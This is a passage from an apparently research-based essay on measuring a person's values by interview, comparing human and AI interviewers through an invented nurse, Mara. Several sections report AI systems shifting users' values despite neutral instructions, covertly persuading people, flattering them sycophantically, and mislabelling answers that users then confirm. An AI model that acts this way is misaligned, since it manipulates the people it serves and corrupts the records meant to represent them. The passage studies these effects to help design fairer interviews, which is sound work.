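All of this weakens a popular check on interviews, which is to ask people whether the results are accurate. The doctors in Burke and colleagues' study reviewed their grids and agreed that they were accurate, which is reassuring but far from conclusive. The same would be true if Mara approved her value profile. Her approval would be stronger evidence if the assistant warned her that the profile probably contained mistakes, put her exact words next to each summary, and asked how sure she was of each entry. An entry she accepts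 with little confidence is worth asking about again.

### Questions that change the values themselves

An interviewer's questions can change what people think as well as what they say, and the "why" questions used in laddering are likely to do so. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that many values are beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few arguments ready for them. If so, having to find reasons for a value should unsettle it. In their experiments, analysing the reasons for particular values changed those values, but only when the researchers hadn't provided supporting arguments.

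An assistant can't copy that protection, because giving Mara arguments for her values would be another way of steering her. It can have her set her weights before and after the laddering, then ask about any large difference. The later weights aren't necessarily better. Maio and Olson found that, among people who tend to adapt their behaviour to those around them, ratings made after the analysis predicted related attitudes less well than the earlier ratings did.

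Other experiments have set out to change values deliberately. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 of them, from 14 articles that used Schwartz's theory. The experiments generally succeeded, with effects that were small to medium on average. Some of the methods have little to do with interviewing, such as showing teenagers scenes from the film *Into the Wild*. Others are uncomfortably close to it:

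- One experiment described a value either as part of human nature or as a product of society. People rated values as more important after the first description.
- Another showed people an invented ranking in which their peers put certain values first, then had them read and write about why those values matter. The target values rose in importance and the opposite ones fell, as Schwartz's circle predicts.
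- In a third, people imagined how pleasant it would be to achieve each of their values. The values became more important to them immediately afterwards, but after three months the increase remained for only three: social justice, social order and protecting the environment.

An interviewer could do any of these by accident. Saying "Most nurses say their patients come first" gives the person a peer ranking, and "How would it feel to see your patients recover?" is an ordinary interview question.

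The best evidence that such changes can last comes from *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), which tested a 30-minute set of exercises designed to make people care more about helping others. Students read about the benefits of helping, ticked helpful things they had done, described a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that helping matters. The control group did similar exercises about whether personality can change. Across three experiments with 142 students in all, the exercises raised the importance students gave to benevolence, in both the United States and Israel, and made them more willing to volunteer. In the third experiment, the increase was still detectable after four weeks.

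Russo and colleagues reported an effect of 0.43 standard deviations at four weeks. With a typical spread of 0.85 points on the PVQ scale, that would be a shift of nearly 0.4 points, close to the margin of error for one person's score on a single value. The shift would be hard to detect in Mara's profile, but scores for every user interviewed this way would move in the same direction.

There are good reasons not to generalize too far from these studies. Most of the participants were students in laboratories, only two of the studies in the review followed people up for long enough to detect lasting change, and unsuccessful experiments may have gone unpublished. Most importantly, the researchers were trying to change people's values, which a careful interviewer is not. (A conversation may not need to have that aim, since Rahman and colleagues found temporary shifts after people talked through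 dilemmas with language models told not to advocate any values.)

Published research may overstate how much questions change behaviour, because studies that find no effect can go unpublished. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behavior*, a meta-analysis of 116 published tests, found that asking people what they intended to do changed what they did by 0.24 standard deviations, with larger effects for more socially desirable behaviour. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized trials covering over 100,000 people and found an effect of only 0.06. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the effect was close to zero (−0.02). The seven trials that used interviews instead of questionnaires had an average effect of 0.02.

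So answering a few questions probably won't change how Mara lives. But these trials measured things like vaccination and drinking, not values, and few of their questions were like asking someone "why is that important to you?" for an hour.

### Whether values are there before the question

People may partly construct their answers during the questioning, from whatever memories and considerations come to mind. The main alternative, which is more intuitive, is that Mara already has a set of values and retrieves them when someone asks, so an interviewer effect is a measurement error.

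In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced the classic evidence that people construct their preferences when asked about them. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a lower chance of a large win. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been looking up how much they already liked each bet, they should have ranked the bets the same way both times. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the money when setting a price and more on the odds when choosing.

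With Baruch Fischhoff, they applied the idea to values in *Knowing What You Want*. They thought people were most likely to have clear preferences about matters that are familiar, simple and directly experienced, and least likely to have them about new and complicated trade-offs.

A similar dispute exists among researchers who study Schwartz's values. Russo and colleagues contrast "value stability", in which an issue activates priorities a person already has, with "value dynamics", in which the person rebuilds those priorities for the issue at hand. One piece of evidence for stability is that adults' scores correlate at around 0.7 with their scores four years later. An experiment in which people rated protecting the environment and economic gain differently depending on the scenario they had read supports the dynamic view. These findings can both be true if, as Rahman and colleagues suggest,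 a person has a broad hierarchy that changes slowly over years, while the priorities active during a particular judgement depend more on the context.

Constructed answers aren't necessarily unstable, either. Hall and colleagues note that knowing whether an attitude is stored or created does little to predict how much it will change. Each time she is asked, Mara might work out anew that she wants to see how her patients turn out, and still reach the same answer for twenty years because she draws on the same experiences. It's less clear that her weights are stable, because she may be working them out for the first time during the interview.

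### What an undistorted answer would be

If Mara is partly making up her mind during the interview, there is no earlier answer to compare with the one she gives, so we need another way to define an undistorted answer.

One possible standard is that an answer stays the same across interviewers. This is easy to test with a second interviewer, and it doesn't assume that values exist before the question. But two interviewers can get the same answer because they both influence the person in the same way, for example if everyone who interviews nurses smiles at the word "patients".

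Another is an answer that Mara endorses on reflection. This gives her the final say, which seems right for a description of her own values. But people endorse false records of their views, and reflection can itself change a value. Her endorsement is more convincing if she gives it some days later and knows how the interviewer arrived at the answer.

Researchers may prefer an answer that predicts later choices, because choices are harder to fake. However, Mara doesn't always act on her values, as when she avoids news of former patients. An interview can also change the choices that its answers are used to predict. Arieli and colleagues' exercises increased both the value students placed on helping and their willingness to volunteer, so the new scores could have predicted volunteering well even though the exercises had produced them.

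A workable definition can combine the first two candidates. An answer is distorted to the extent that it depends on something about the interview that the person would consider irrelevant. If Mara gives new nurses more weight because a question reminded her of someone she trained, she would probably say the question helped. If she does so because the interviewer nodded, she would probably want to reconsider. This definition still relies on her judgement, and some cases will be unclear, but it distinguishes helping someone think from distorting their answer. It also suggests testing whether the profile changes when the nods, the order of the questions or the interviewer change.

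### Measuring differences between interviewers

Survey researchers have a standard formula for how much interviewers reduce the precision of a survey:

variance inflation = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of interviews each interviewer conducts, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. This ρ is different from the one van Rekom and Wierenga used for two-way links. Suppose 20 interviewers each talk to 50 nurses, and ρ is 0.02. The inflation is 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. The average from these 1,000 interviews is then only as precise as the average from about 505 interviews would be if interviewers made no difference. With 100 interviewers doing 10 interviews each, the inflation would be only 1.18, and the equivalent number would be about 847.

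A small ρ does so much damage because an interviewer's influence doesn't average out over that interviewer's own 50 interviews. The same ρ matters much less for one person's profile. An interviewer typically shifts an answer by the square root of ρ times the standard deviation of all the answers. If nurses' weights for patients have a standard deviation of 10 points, an interviewer would typically move Mara's weight by √0.02 × 10, or about 1.4 points. That is much less than the roughly 11 points the weight for new nurses would have to rise before the ward beat the clinic. Questions that need a lot of probing tend to have a higher ρ, but even at 0.10 the typical shift would be only about 3 points.

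To estimate ρ, researchers have to assign people to interviewers at random. If one interviewer sees only ward nurses and another only clinic nurses, their results will differ even if neither influences anyone. ρ also measures only differences between interviewers, so if all 20 encourage nurses to talk about patients to the same degree, it could be zero even though every profile is skewed in the same direction. Researchers can't estimate ρ from a study with a single interviewer, such as Burke and colleagues'.

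## Having an AI conduct the interview

Computers have conducted parts of these interviews since the 1970s. PEGASUS, a program that Mildred Shaw described in 1978, elicited repertory grids at a terminal. It compared each new construct with the earlier ones during the session, and if two had nearly identical ratings, it prompted the person for an element that would separate them. The grid of Mara, the invented nurse, left open whether she links seeing how people turn out with being trusted to decide. Adding a job with long follow-up and a strict supervisor would have helped to show whether she does.

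PEGASUS could find such pairs by arithmetic because a grid consists of numbers. Laddering is harder to automate, since the next question depends on what the last answer meant. Tim Rietz and Alexander Maedche built a laddering chatbot called Ladderbot. According to *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022), a notice from their institute at KIT in Karlsruhe, people who used it gave twice as many answers, and the answers were about 30% longer. The comparison was probably with paper forms, since Rietz (2021), in *Designing AI-Based Systems for Qualitative Data Collection and Analysis*, tested the chatbot against two versions of paper-and-pencil laddering. Together the figures imply roughly 2.6 times as much text, but they don't show that the chatbot drew out anything more important.

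Newer systems use a large language model as the interviewer. In 2025, Hanschmann and colleagues used LadderChat to interview people about smartwatches. In *LadderTeam*, Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026) consider that work preliminary support for the idea, and their own system shows in more detail how such an interview can run.

### One turn of an automated ladder

LadderTeam interviews people about software, starting from a vague comment on a screen design, such as "something feels off". A human picks out the ambiguous phrase, and the interviewing model offers four possible meanings. The meaning the person chooses becomes the topic for the rest of the interview.

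Each turn then has five steps. Suppose Mara's topic is control of her hours, and she has just said that she could take her mother to treatment.

1. A model classifies the answer as an attribute, a consequence or a value. This one is a consequence.
2. Ordinary program code checks the chain. The interview can end once the chain has at least one answer of each kind, with a consequence before the value, and is at least three steps deep. The code also breaks off an interview that is stuck or going in circles.
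3. A second model, the judge, scores the last question and answer. It looks for repeated tactics and for drift away from the topic. If the conversation had moved on to hospital parking, the system would tell the interviewer to return to Mara's hours.
4. The interviewing model writes the next question. In one mode, it has to use the tactic that the judge suggests.
5. Mara replies, the system saves her answer, and the cycle starts again.

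Some of this design would suit a personal assistant. The stopping rule is ordinary code, so anyone can inspect it, and the judge is a different model from the interviewer, so no model evaluates its own output. The guard against drift may be less suitable. A software team wants the interview to stay on the screen, but Mara's most useful answers came after she moved from rotas to her mother, and a strict guard might have steered her back. An assistant should probably allow a change of subject when the person's own reasons led there, and intervene only when the interviewer's questions caused it.

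### Accepting an answer too soon

Aithal and colleagues tested the system in 216 interviews with scripted respondents, some reluctant and some terse. Respondents gave their final answer only after the interviewer asked a good enough question. If a question was generic and ignored the respondent's own words, the respondent gave the same answer again. If the interviewer failed to build on a new answer, the respondent returned to an earlier, more dismissive one. Each script had a fixed set of replies, so differences between interviews that used the same script came from the questioning.

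The researchers tried four language models and three methods of questioning. Of the 216 interviews, 214 (99.1%) finished normally, but only 175 (81.0%) reached the scripted final answer.

| Method of questioning | Finished | Reached the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Laddering from attribute to consequence to value | 72 of 72 | 64 of 72 (89%) |
| "Five whys", which looks for a root cause | 70 of 72 | 52 of 72 (72%) |
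| "Jobs to be done", which asks about a situation, an aim, an outcome and an obstacle | 72 of 72 | 59 of 72 (82%) |

So at least 39 interviews were treated as complete when they weren't, typically because the interviewer had accepted an intermediate answer as the last one. The efficiency score was misleading here because it rewarded short interviews. With the terse respondent and the five whys, two of the models averaged four turns and earned a perfect efficiency score, yet missed the final answer in 6 of 18 interviews. The two interviews that didn't finish failed because repeated "why" questions produced so many overlapping words that the code wrongly classified the conversation as going in circles.

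A more powerful model may not fix this. Gemma4:12B, which is small enough to run on a local computer, reached the final answer in 49 of its 54 interviews, compared with 46 for GPT-5.5 and 42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The interviews covered only three software problems, so this is weak evidence for ranking the models, but it suggests that the stopping rule is part of the cause.

The 81% also doesn't measure how often an AI reaches people's values, because LadderTeam's laddering method counts something as a "value" only if it is a concrete requirement that a software team could build. For Mara, that would be "the ward should keep my Tuesday afternoons free". An interviewer using that definition would stop there, well before reaching "you don't leave people halfway".

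Scripts also differ from people in that each already contains a final answer, so pressing a script does no harm. With the reluctant respondent, GPT-5.5 and Gemma4:12B both reached the end of every laddering interview, but GPT-5.5 reused its tactics 28% of the time, compared with 3% for Gemma4:12B. Mara might respond to such repeated pressure by making something up.

Asking Mara whether she would still want something if her mother were well helps to show what she values for its own sake. It also helps the interviewer avoid stopping too early. If her ladder had ended at free Tuesdays, a "no" would show that she wants them for a reason the interviewer has not reached.

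### From a slogan to a values card

Moral Graph Elicitation, the method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed, doesn't depend on climbing a ladder. Its chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, asks what a person pays attention to when making a choice. People rarely answer that directly. They tend to offer goals, rules or slogans, so the chatbot has several ways to get past them:

- It asks what the person looks for when choosing by the value in question.
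- If the answer is a rule or slogan, it asks what good thing the rule protects.
- If the person is stuck, it asks for a story about a time they lived by the value.
- If they can't think of one, it asks about someone they admire and what that person would notice.

Suppose Mara starts by saying "patients come first". If the AI asks what she looks at when she decides that, she might say she checks whether anyone who knows the patient will still be there in a month. That answer is much more specific than the slogan, and an assistant can look for it in a job description.

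The chatbot then checks whether each thing the person attends to is merely a means to something else. What remains should be something the person considers part of living well. Finally, a separate prompt turns the list into a values card with a title, a short summary and the things to look for. The person can ask for changes until the card seems right. Mara's might be called "Seeing people through" and list:

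- whether someone who knows the patient will still be around in a month
- people who would otherwise go through treatment with strangers
- news of how former patients are doing

The card would rightly leave out free Tuesday afternoons, because it describes her values and the afternoons are a means of looking after her mother. But her assistant still needs this information this winter, so it should record the afternoons separately as a requirement.

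### What people approved

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each considered how ChatGPT should respond to one of three messages: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, or one asking about the weapons used by the rioters of January 6. Participants also judged whether some people's cards were wiser than others', and the researchers used these judgments to combine the cards into a shared guide for a model. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes. 97% of participants arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. Those who had opened with an ideological slogan felt no less well represented than the others.

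This is encouraging, especially for such a short interview. But a published transcript shows that someone can approve a card that differs from what she said. The participant began by calling abortion murder. When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she recalled once thinking she was pregnant. She wrote that she would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself, but that she now thinks about how others would feel. The chatbot later asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed in almost the chatbot's own words.

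Her card, "Religious Adherence", lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing" that she hadn't mentioned and leaves out other people's feelings, which she had brought up. She objected that she couldn't encourage people to follow other religions. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her, even though the study was designed to produce a shared guide, and asked again. She accepted, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without adding that condition.

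Some of the card's wording may have come from another participant. Before showing anyone a new card, the software searched for an earlier one that seemed to express the same value and, if it found one, showed that instead. The 500 participants ended up with 85 distinct values, and 95% later said the merged version represented them well. Merging is reasonable for a guide that many people will share, but it would be a mistake in a personal profile, because a card from another nurse might sound right to Mara and still omit the strangers in the chemotherapy ward.

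The 89.1% therefore shows that people found their cards acceptable, but not that the cards were accurate or distinctive. People often accept false records of their own views, as Hall and colleagues found with the altered survey answers, and nobody had to tell their own card from a stranger's. A harder test would ask Mara to find her card among several from other nurses.

### AI and human interviewers compared

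The most direct comparison is a small, recent study. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to an AI or a human interviewer. The interviews were by text chat and covered times the students had needed help with their studies. The AI and human interviewers used the same main questions and could add follow-ups. The students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a human.

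| Average per interview | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Seconds taken to produce the next question | 3 | 39 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI collected 65% more text in about the same time, a median of roughly 28 to 29 minutes in both groups, by asking more questions. Individual answers were shorter, although that difference could be chance. The number of questions partly reflects the researchers' settings, since seven of the 20 AI interviews used every follow-up allowed.

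There was no significant difference in specificity, but with so few students, the human interviewers could still have had an advantage of up to 0.7 points on the five-point scale. In a value profile, half a point might be the difference between Mara saying "I like helping people" and describing a particular patient she still wonders about.

Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human skipped any. The students may have felt less rude refusing a machine, or found the follow-ups repetitive. The first explanation would be good news for a personal interview, because if Mara feels free to skip a question, she won't answer it just to be polite.

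Guven and colleagues used a small model with about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than the best current ones, so a stronger model might do better. On the first day it malfunctioned, repeating questions and in one case producing long irrelevant passages, and they discarded all four of that day's AI interviews. The human interviews could also have been better, since the two interviewers had some training but were not experts, and they worked by typing, without tone of voice or facial expression. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software, reports the same experiment, so it isn't a second confirmation. It also states that the result doesn't mean AI can replace expert interviewers.

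An even smaller study looked at the interviewers' mistakes. Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, compared five interviews by GPT-4 with six by students who had just had a ten-minute lesson in interviewing. The topic was politics. Coders counted an average of 72 breaches of the guidelines in each AI interview and 64 in each human one, but the two made different mistakes:

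- Human interviewers accounted for 94% of the failures to restate an answer and check that they had understood it.
- The AI accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up a surprising or unclear answer.
- The AI was responsible for 67% of the cases of judging an answer, usually with praise such as calling a definition "quite insightful".
- Humans were responsible for 75% of the cases of suggesting an answer.

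With only 11 interviews, these percentages are rough. For laddering, the missed follow-ups are the most worrying problem, because the method consists mostly of follow-ups. The same AI had asked follow-ups properly in earlier tests, and the researchers suspect that small changes to its instructions caused the lapse. A company would need to retest the interview each time it updated its assistant, even if nobody had meant to change the interview.

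Answers to the AI were longer, averaging 52 words against 33. Within the AI interviews, spoken answers were about 63 tokens long and typed answers about 21. One observer noticed a respondent concentrating so hard on writing good sentences that she didn't elaborate. Mara should be able to choose whether to speak or type. Because that choice can affect how much she says, it is one more reason not to judge a topic's importance by the length of her answers.

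### Fluent questions and missing reasons

An interviewer can hold a good conversation without learning what the person values. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023) had 399 employees of a large technology company discuss what they wanted from AI systems, such as safety and fairness. One group talked to a basic chatbot that always asked them to elaborate and then to give an example. The other two groups talked to a chatbot running on GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote its own follow-ups. For one of these two groups, the chatbot also summarized the conversation at the end and asked whether the summary was right.

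The researchers coded 39 of the conversations, dividing each into three segments. Most answers were relevant (87%) and clear (82%). But only 32% of the segments revealed why the person held a belief, and only 22% contained a concrete example to support the person's reasons. The language model did no better than the fixed questions on either measure, although people enjoyed talking to it more. (With 13 coded conversations per group, only a large difference would have shown up.)

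The chatbot's questions suggest a cause. One participant thought it extremely important that AI not cause emotional harm. The chatbot asked what steps would prevent such harm, then asked for an example, but never asked why preventing it mattered to that person. The examples concerned an overweight person and a suicidal teenager, not the participant's own life. In another conversation, the chatbot said it completely agreed that AI should not be biased, which made that answer seem like the preferred one.

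This study had no human interviewers, so it can't show that people would have done better. GPT-3.5-turbo is also long out of date, and a discussion of AI policy invites abstract answers. Still, the wording problem is easy to recognize. Mara may answer in general terms if an assistant asks why continuity of care matters in nursing, but she is more likely to talk about herself if it asks about a patient she still thinks about. The chatbot in Moral Graph Elicitation asks for personal stories for much the same reason.

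The closing summary was not a reliable safeguard. One participant complained that it left out one of their most important points even after two reminders. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) found a related problem in 66 interviews that participants ran themselves with a customized chatbot. People generally liked the short conversations, and 61 of the submissions had the expected structure, but neither shows that the summaries were faithful. The paper recommends collecting full transcripts where possible.

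### Eighty-one thousand interviews

*Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (Cotter, De and Kumar, 2026) describes the largest use of the method so far, in which Anthropic used an AI interviewer to collect the views of nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. No team of human interviewers could easily match that, so there is little doubt that the method is practical on a large scale. The fixed questions included what participants had last used a chatbot for and what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand.

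Cotter and colleagues, who conduct and teach interview research, argue that AI interviews produce data without the understanding that interviews are supposed to provide. They argue this partly because a program follows instructions, while a person responds to tone, demeanour and whatever else comes up. They are right about text interviews, where nobody hears Mara's voice change when she mentions her mother. Their argument is less convincing about the questions themselves, since a language model can write a follow-up that its designers never thought of.

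Cotter and colleagues also argue that an interviewer's own life experience helps. Someone who grew up poor may find it easier to discuss debt with a person from a similar background. A former ward nurse might understand at once what Mara means by "they go home and you never hear". But she might also assume that Mara minds it for the same reasons she did, and stop asking. Cotter and colleagues offer no measurements of whether shared experience more often leads to better questions or to fewer questions.

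Their point about reflexivity matters more in practice. Good qualitative researchers consider how their own background and choices may have shaped the answers, then tell their readers. An AI interviewer has no life history to disclose, but its developers made many choices. They note that Anthropic did not specify the prompts behind its follow-up questions, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how the questions might have steered people. An assistant that interviews Mara should let her read its instructions and the reason for any question she wonders about.

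## Testing whether the AI interviewer changes the answers

Neutral instructions don't guarantee a neutral interview. Rahman and colleagues told three commercial models not to advocate any values or recommend a decision, but people's value scores still shifted after they talked to one of the models, and in the same direction for all three. So if Mara, the invented nurse, read her AI interviewer's instructions, she would notice an obvious push towards some answers, but she couldn't rule out a less obvious influence.

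### Ten minutes with a neutral AI

The experiment had three rounds. In each, 200 US adults read a dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote that person some advice, and completed part of the PVQ-RR. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to other people. One poster wondered whether to take a better-paid job elsewhere and leave a city that both partners liked. Another planned to move out of a home where he did most of the caring for a younger sibling.

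Only the second round involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These 150 people talked for up to ten minutes with a model identified on screen only as a "thinking partner", then wrote their advice. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth considering, so the model couldn't start by agreeing with a view the person had already stated. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

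To avoid showing anyone the same portrait twice, the researchers split the 57 portraits into three blocks of 19, each with one portrait per value. One portrait is too few to measure a single value well, so they scored only the four broad regions of Schwartz's circle. They first checked the blocks on 100 other people, who completed all three. Scores from one block correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire. These correlations are inflated because each block is part of the full questionnaire, but different blocks also correlated with each other at 0.79 on average. Average scores differed between blocks by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the effect the study later found, so the researchers varied the order of the blocks and adjusted for it.

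They combined the four scores into a measure of personal focus:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

Each score is multiplied by the number of portraits used to calculate it. A positive result means the person gives more weight to personal interests than to relations with others.

Personal focus rose by 0.43 points after people talked to ChatGPT, 0.38 after Claude and 0.31 after Gemini, compared with the group that only read (0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations). Most of this came from self-enhancement, which rose by more than half a point. Uncentred self-transcendence scores hardly changed, so people seem to have rated success and status higher without caring less about others.

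On the next task, which used a new dilemma and no AI, the other groups' scores differed from the reading group's by between −0.06 and +0.08. About a third of the narrowing came from the reading group's scores continuing to rise, and the rest came from the other groups' scores falling back.

A shift that fades this quickly can still do harm. People often consult an assistant while they are making up their minds, which is when the shift is largest. If an assistant stored Mara's scores right after such a conversation, it would also preserve a change that might fade within minutes. The change would slightly favour the ward, which offers more status. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before the conversation, by a separate method, or again after a delay.

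Asking Mara whether the interviewer seemed fair probably wouldn't help. Participants' ratings of the AI on qualities such as trustworthiness and likeability did not significantly predict how far their scores moved.

The study has several limitations. It had no group without AI, so it measures what a conversation adds to reading an AI's text, not the total effect of using AI. The conversation also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer, so some of the shift may come from extra time to think. The dilemmas belonged to strangers, and Mara might be easier to influence about her own mother, or harder because she has thought about it more. The main outcome was a questionnaire, and the researchers did not score which option people recommended.

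They did compare the wording of the advice with that of the conversations. People's advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. This overlap may matter more than the change in scores for a profile in Mara's own words. If the interviewer says "continuity of care" and she repeats it two minutes later, the phrase will look like hers.

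### When the AI favours one side

An AI that tries to change someone's mind can have a longer-lasting effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight acts on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot secretly tried to lower a high rating or raise a low one. For the other four, it talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

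When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Ratings didn't change after the unrelated conversations. People found the two kinds of chatbot equally likable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the persuasion.

This design may not fully separate the chatbot's influence from ordinary drift in the ratings. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate the same thing again. The average for the unrelated conversations was already near the middle, so that comparison wouldn't reveal the drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled drift out, but choosing the direction at random would have been a cleaner test.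 They also say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the increase was not statistically significant.

A chatbot can also influence people without giving them false information. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one framed them to favour more spending and another to favour less. On average, people's preferences moved in the direction of the framing. But about a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, often becoming more committed to their original position. An average can therefore understate how many people an interviewer affects, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

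Suggested wording can also change a person's answers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An AI writing assistant that favoured one side changed both what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same kind of shift in two later experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Rahman and colleagues add that warning people didn't reduce the effect. An AI interviewer should therefore give Mara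 an empty text box with no suggested replies.

An AI interviewer is more likely to flatter than to argue. In a 2026 *Science* paper cited by Rahman and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues report that sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear, makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI. Jain and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues also cite, report that models often become more sycophantic when they have context from earlier interaction, as a personal assistant usually does. If the assistant knows that Mara is proud of her independence, it may praise every answer that mentions it.

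### Saying yes to the wrong label

An AI can also misrecord an answer and then get the person to approve the mistake. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) tested this confirmation step in a survey of 1,800 people in July 2024. In one of three randomly assigned groups, a chatbot sorted each written answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. Three human coders later sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question.

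| Question | Chatbot's labels that respondents confirmed | Chatbot's labels that coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

If the coders were right, 33 of every 100 labels for the reasons behind people's views of the economy were wrong. Respondents rejected only 4 of every 100, so they must have accepted at least 29 of the 33 wrong ones. Survey researchers call this tendency to agree acquiescence.

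The coders may sometimes have been wrong, because respondents know what they meant and coders have only a few words to go on. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers, so acquiescence more likely explains much of the gap. When people rejected a label, they often picked a closely related one, so most of the errors were probably not large. The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but people wouldn't be any better at catching the ones that remained.

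These mistakes arose in ordinary use, unlike the switched answers in experiments on choice blindness. The categories were also far simpler than values. If an assistant asked Mara "So you value benevolence, is that right?", she would almost certainly say yes. Barari and colleagues suggest offering several possible categories instead. For Mara, these could include two readings of her answer, her exact words, and "none of these".

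### What people will tell a machine

People can also answer an AI differently than they would a human interviewer because they are more honest with the AI. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI interviewing by voice and cites years of research suggesting that people may reveal more to automated surveys than to human interviewers, especially about sensitive subjects. Three of the paper's four authors work at a company, VKL Research. Mara might find it easier to tell a machine that she avoids news of former patients, or that she is tired of looking after junior nurses.

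This advantage may shrink as the machine becomes more humanlike. In one study they cite, people disclosed more about themselves to a more conversational chatbot, but their answers also became slightly more socially desirable. Most of the older research concerns surveys, where respondents can expect never to meet the questioner again, whereas Mara's assistant will remember what she said and use it. She might be less frank with it than with an anonymous form, especially if she wonders whether her employer could see the record.

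A difference between AI and human interviews doesn't show which of them distorted the answers. Comparing both with a form that people fill in alone helps to identify the source. If the AI interview and the form produce similar answers but the human interview doesn't, the human's presence probably changed the answers. If the human interview matches the form and the AI interview doesn't, the AI may have changed them.

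### Five places where the interview can go wrong

Knowing that an AI interviewer changes the answers is of little use to a developer unless they also know which step of the interview changes them. Each step can distort the answers in a different way, and a developer can test for each distortion by changing that step for a random half of users.

| Step | How it could change Mara's profile | What to vary |
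|---|---|---|
| Opening examples | "For instance, helping patients" gets her talking about patients, and she never mentions her hours | Give an example or give none |
| Choice of probe | The AI asks four questions about her patients and one about her free afternoons | Let the AI choose, or give each topic the same number of questions |
| Paraphrase | "They go home and you never hear" becomes "continuity of care" | Reword her answer or repeat it exactly |
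| Summary | She approves a card that contains something she didn't say | Add a false entry and see whether she removes it |
| Memory | An old note that she is "caring" leads to more questions about caring | Show the AI her earlier profile or hide it |

An AI interviewer's paraphrase can mislead later readers of Mara's profile as well as Mara herself. AI-assisted text tends towards particular words and tones, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how this alters readers' impressions of the writer's views. The main reader of Mara's profile will be another model, which has no way to detect that "continuity of care" wasn't her phrase unless the record shows who said it first.

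Memory is the most worrying step because its errors can build on one another. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Working with the biased AI made people more biased. One's own values are easier to read than an ambiguous set of faces, but Mara may be just as unsure how to weigh her patients against the new nurses. If a stored summary exaggerates her concern for patients and she accepts it, her next answers will seem to confirm the exaggeration.

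### Why agreement isn't enough

The obvious check is to interview Mara twice and compare the results, but this can't detect a push that is the same both times. Her answer in an interview can be written as:

answer = what she would have said without the push + the model's push + chance variation

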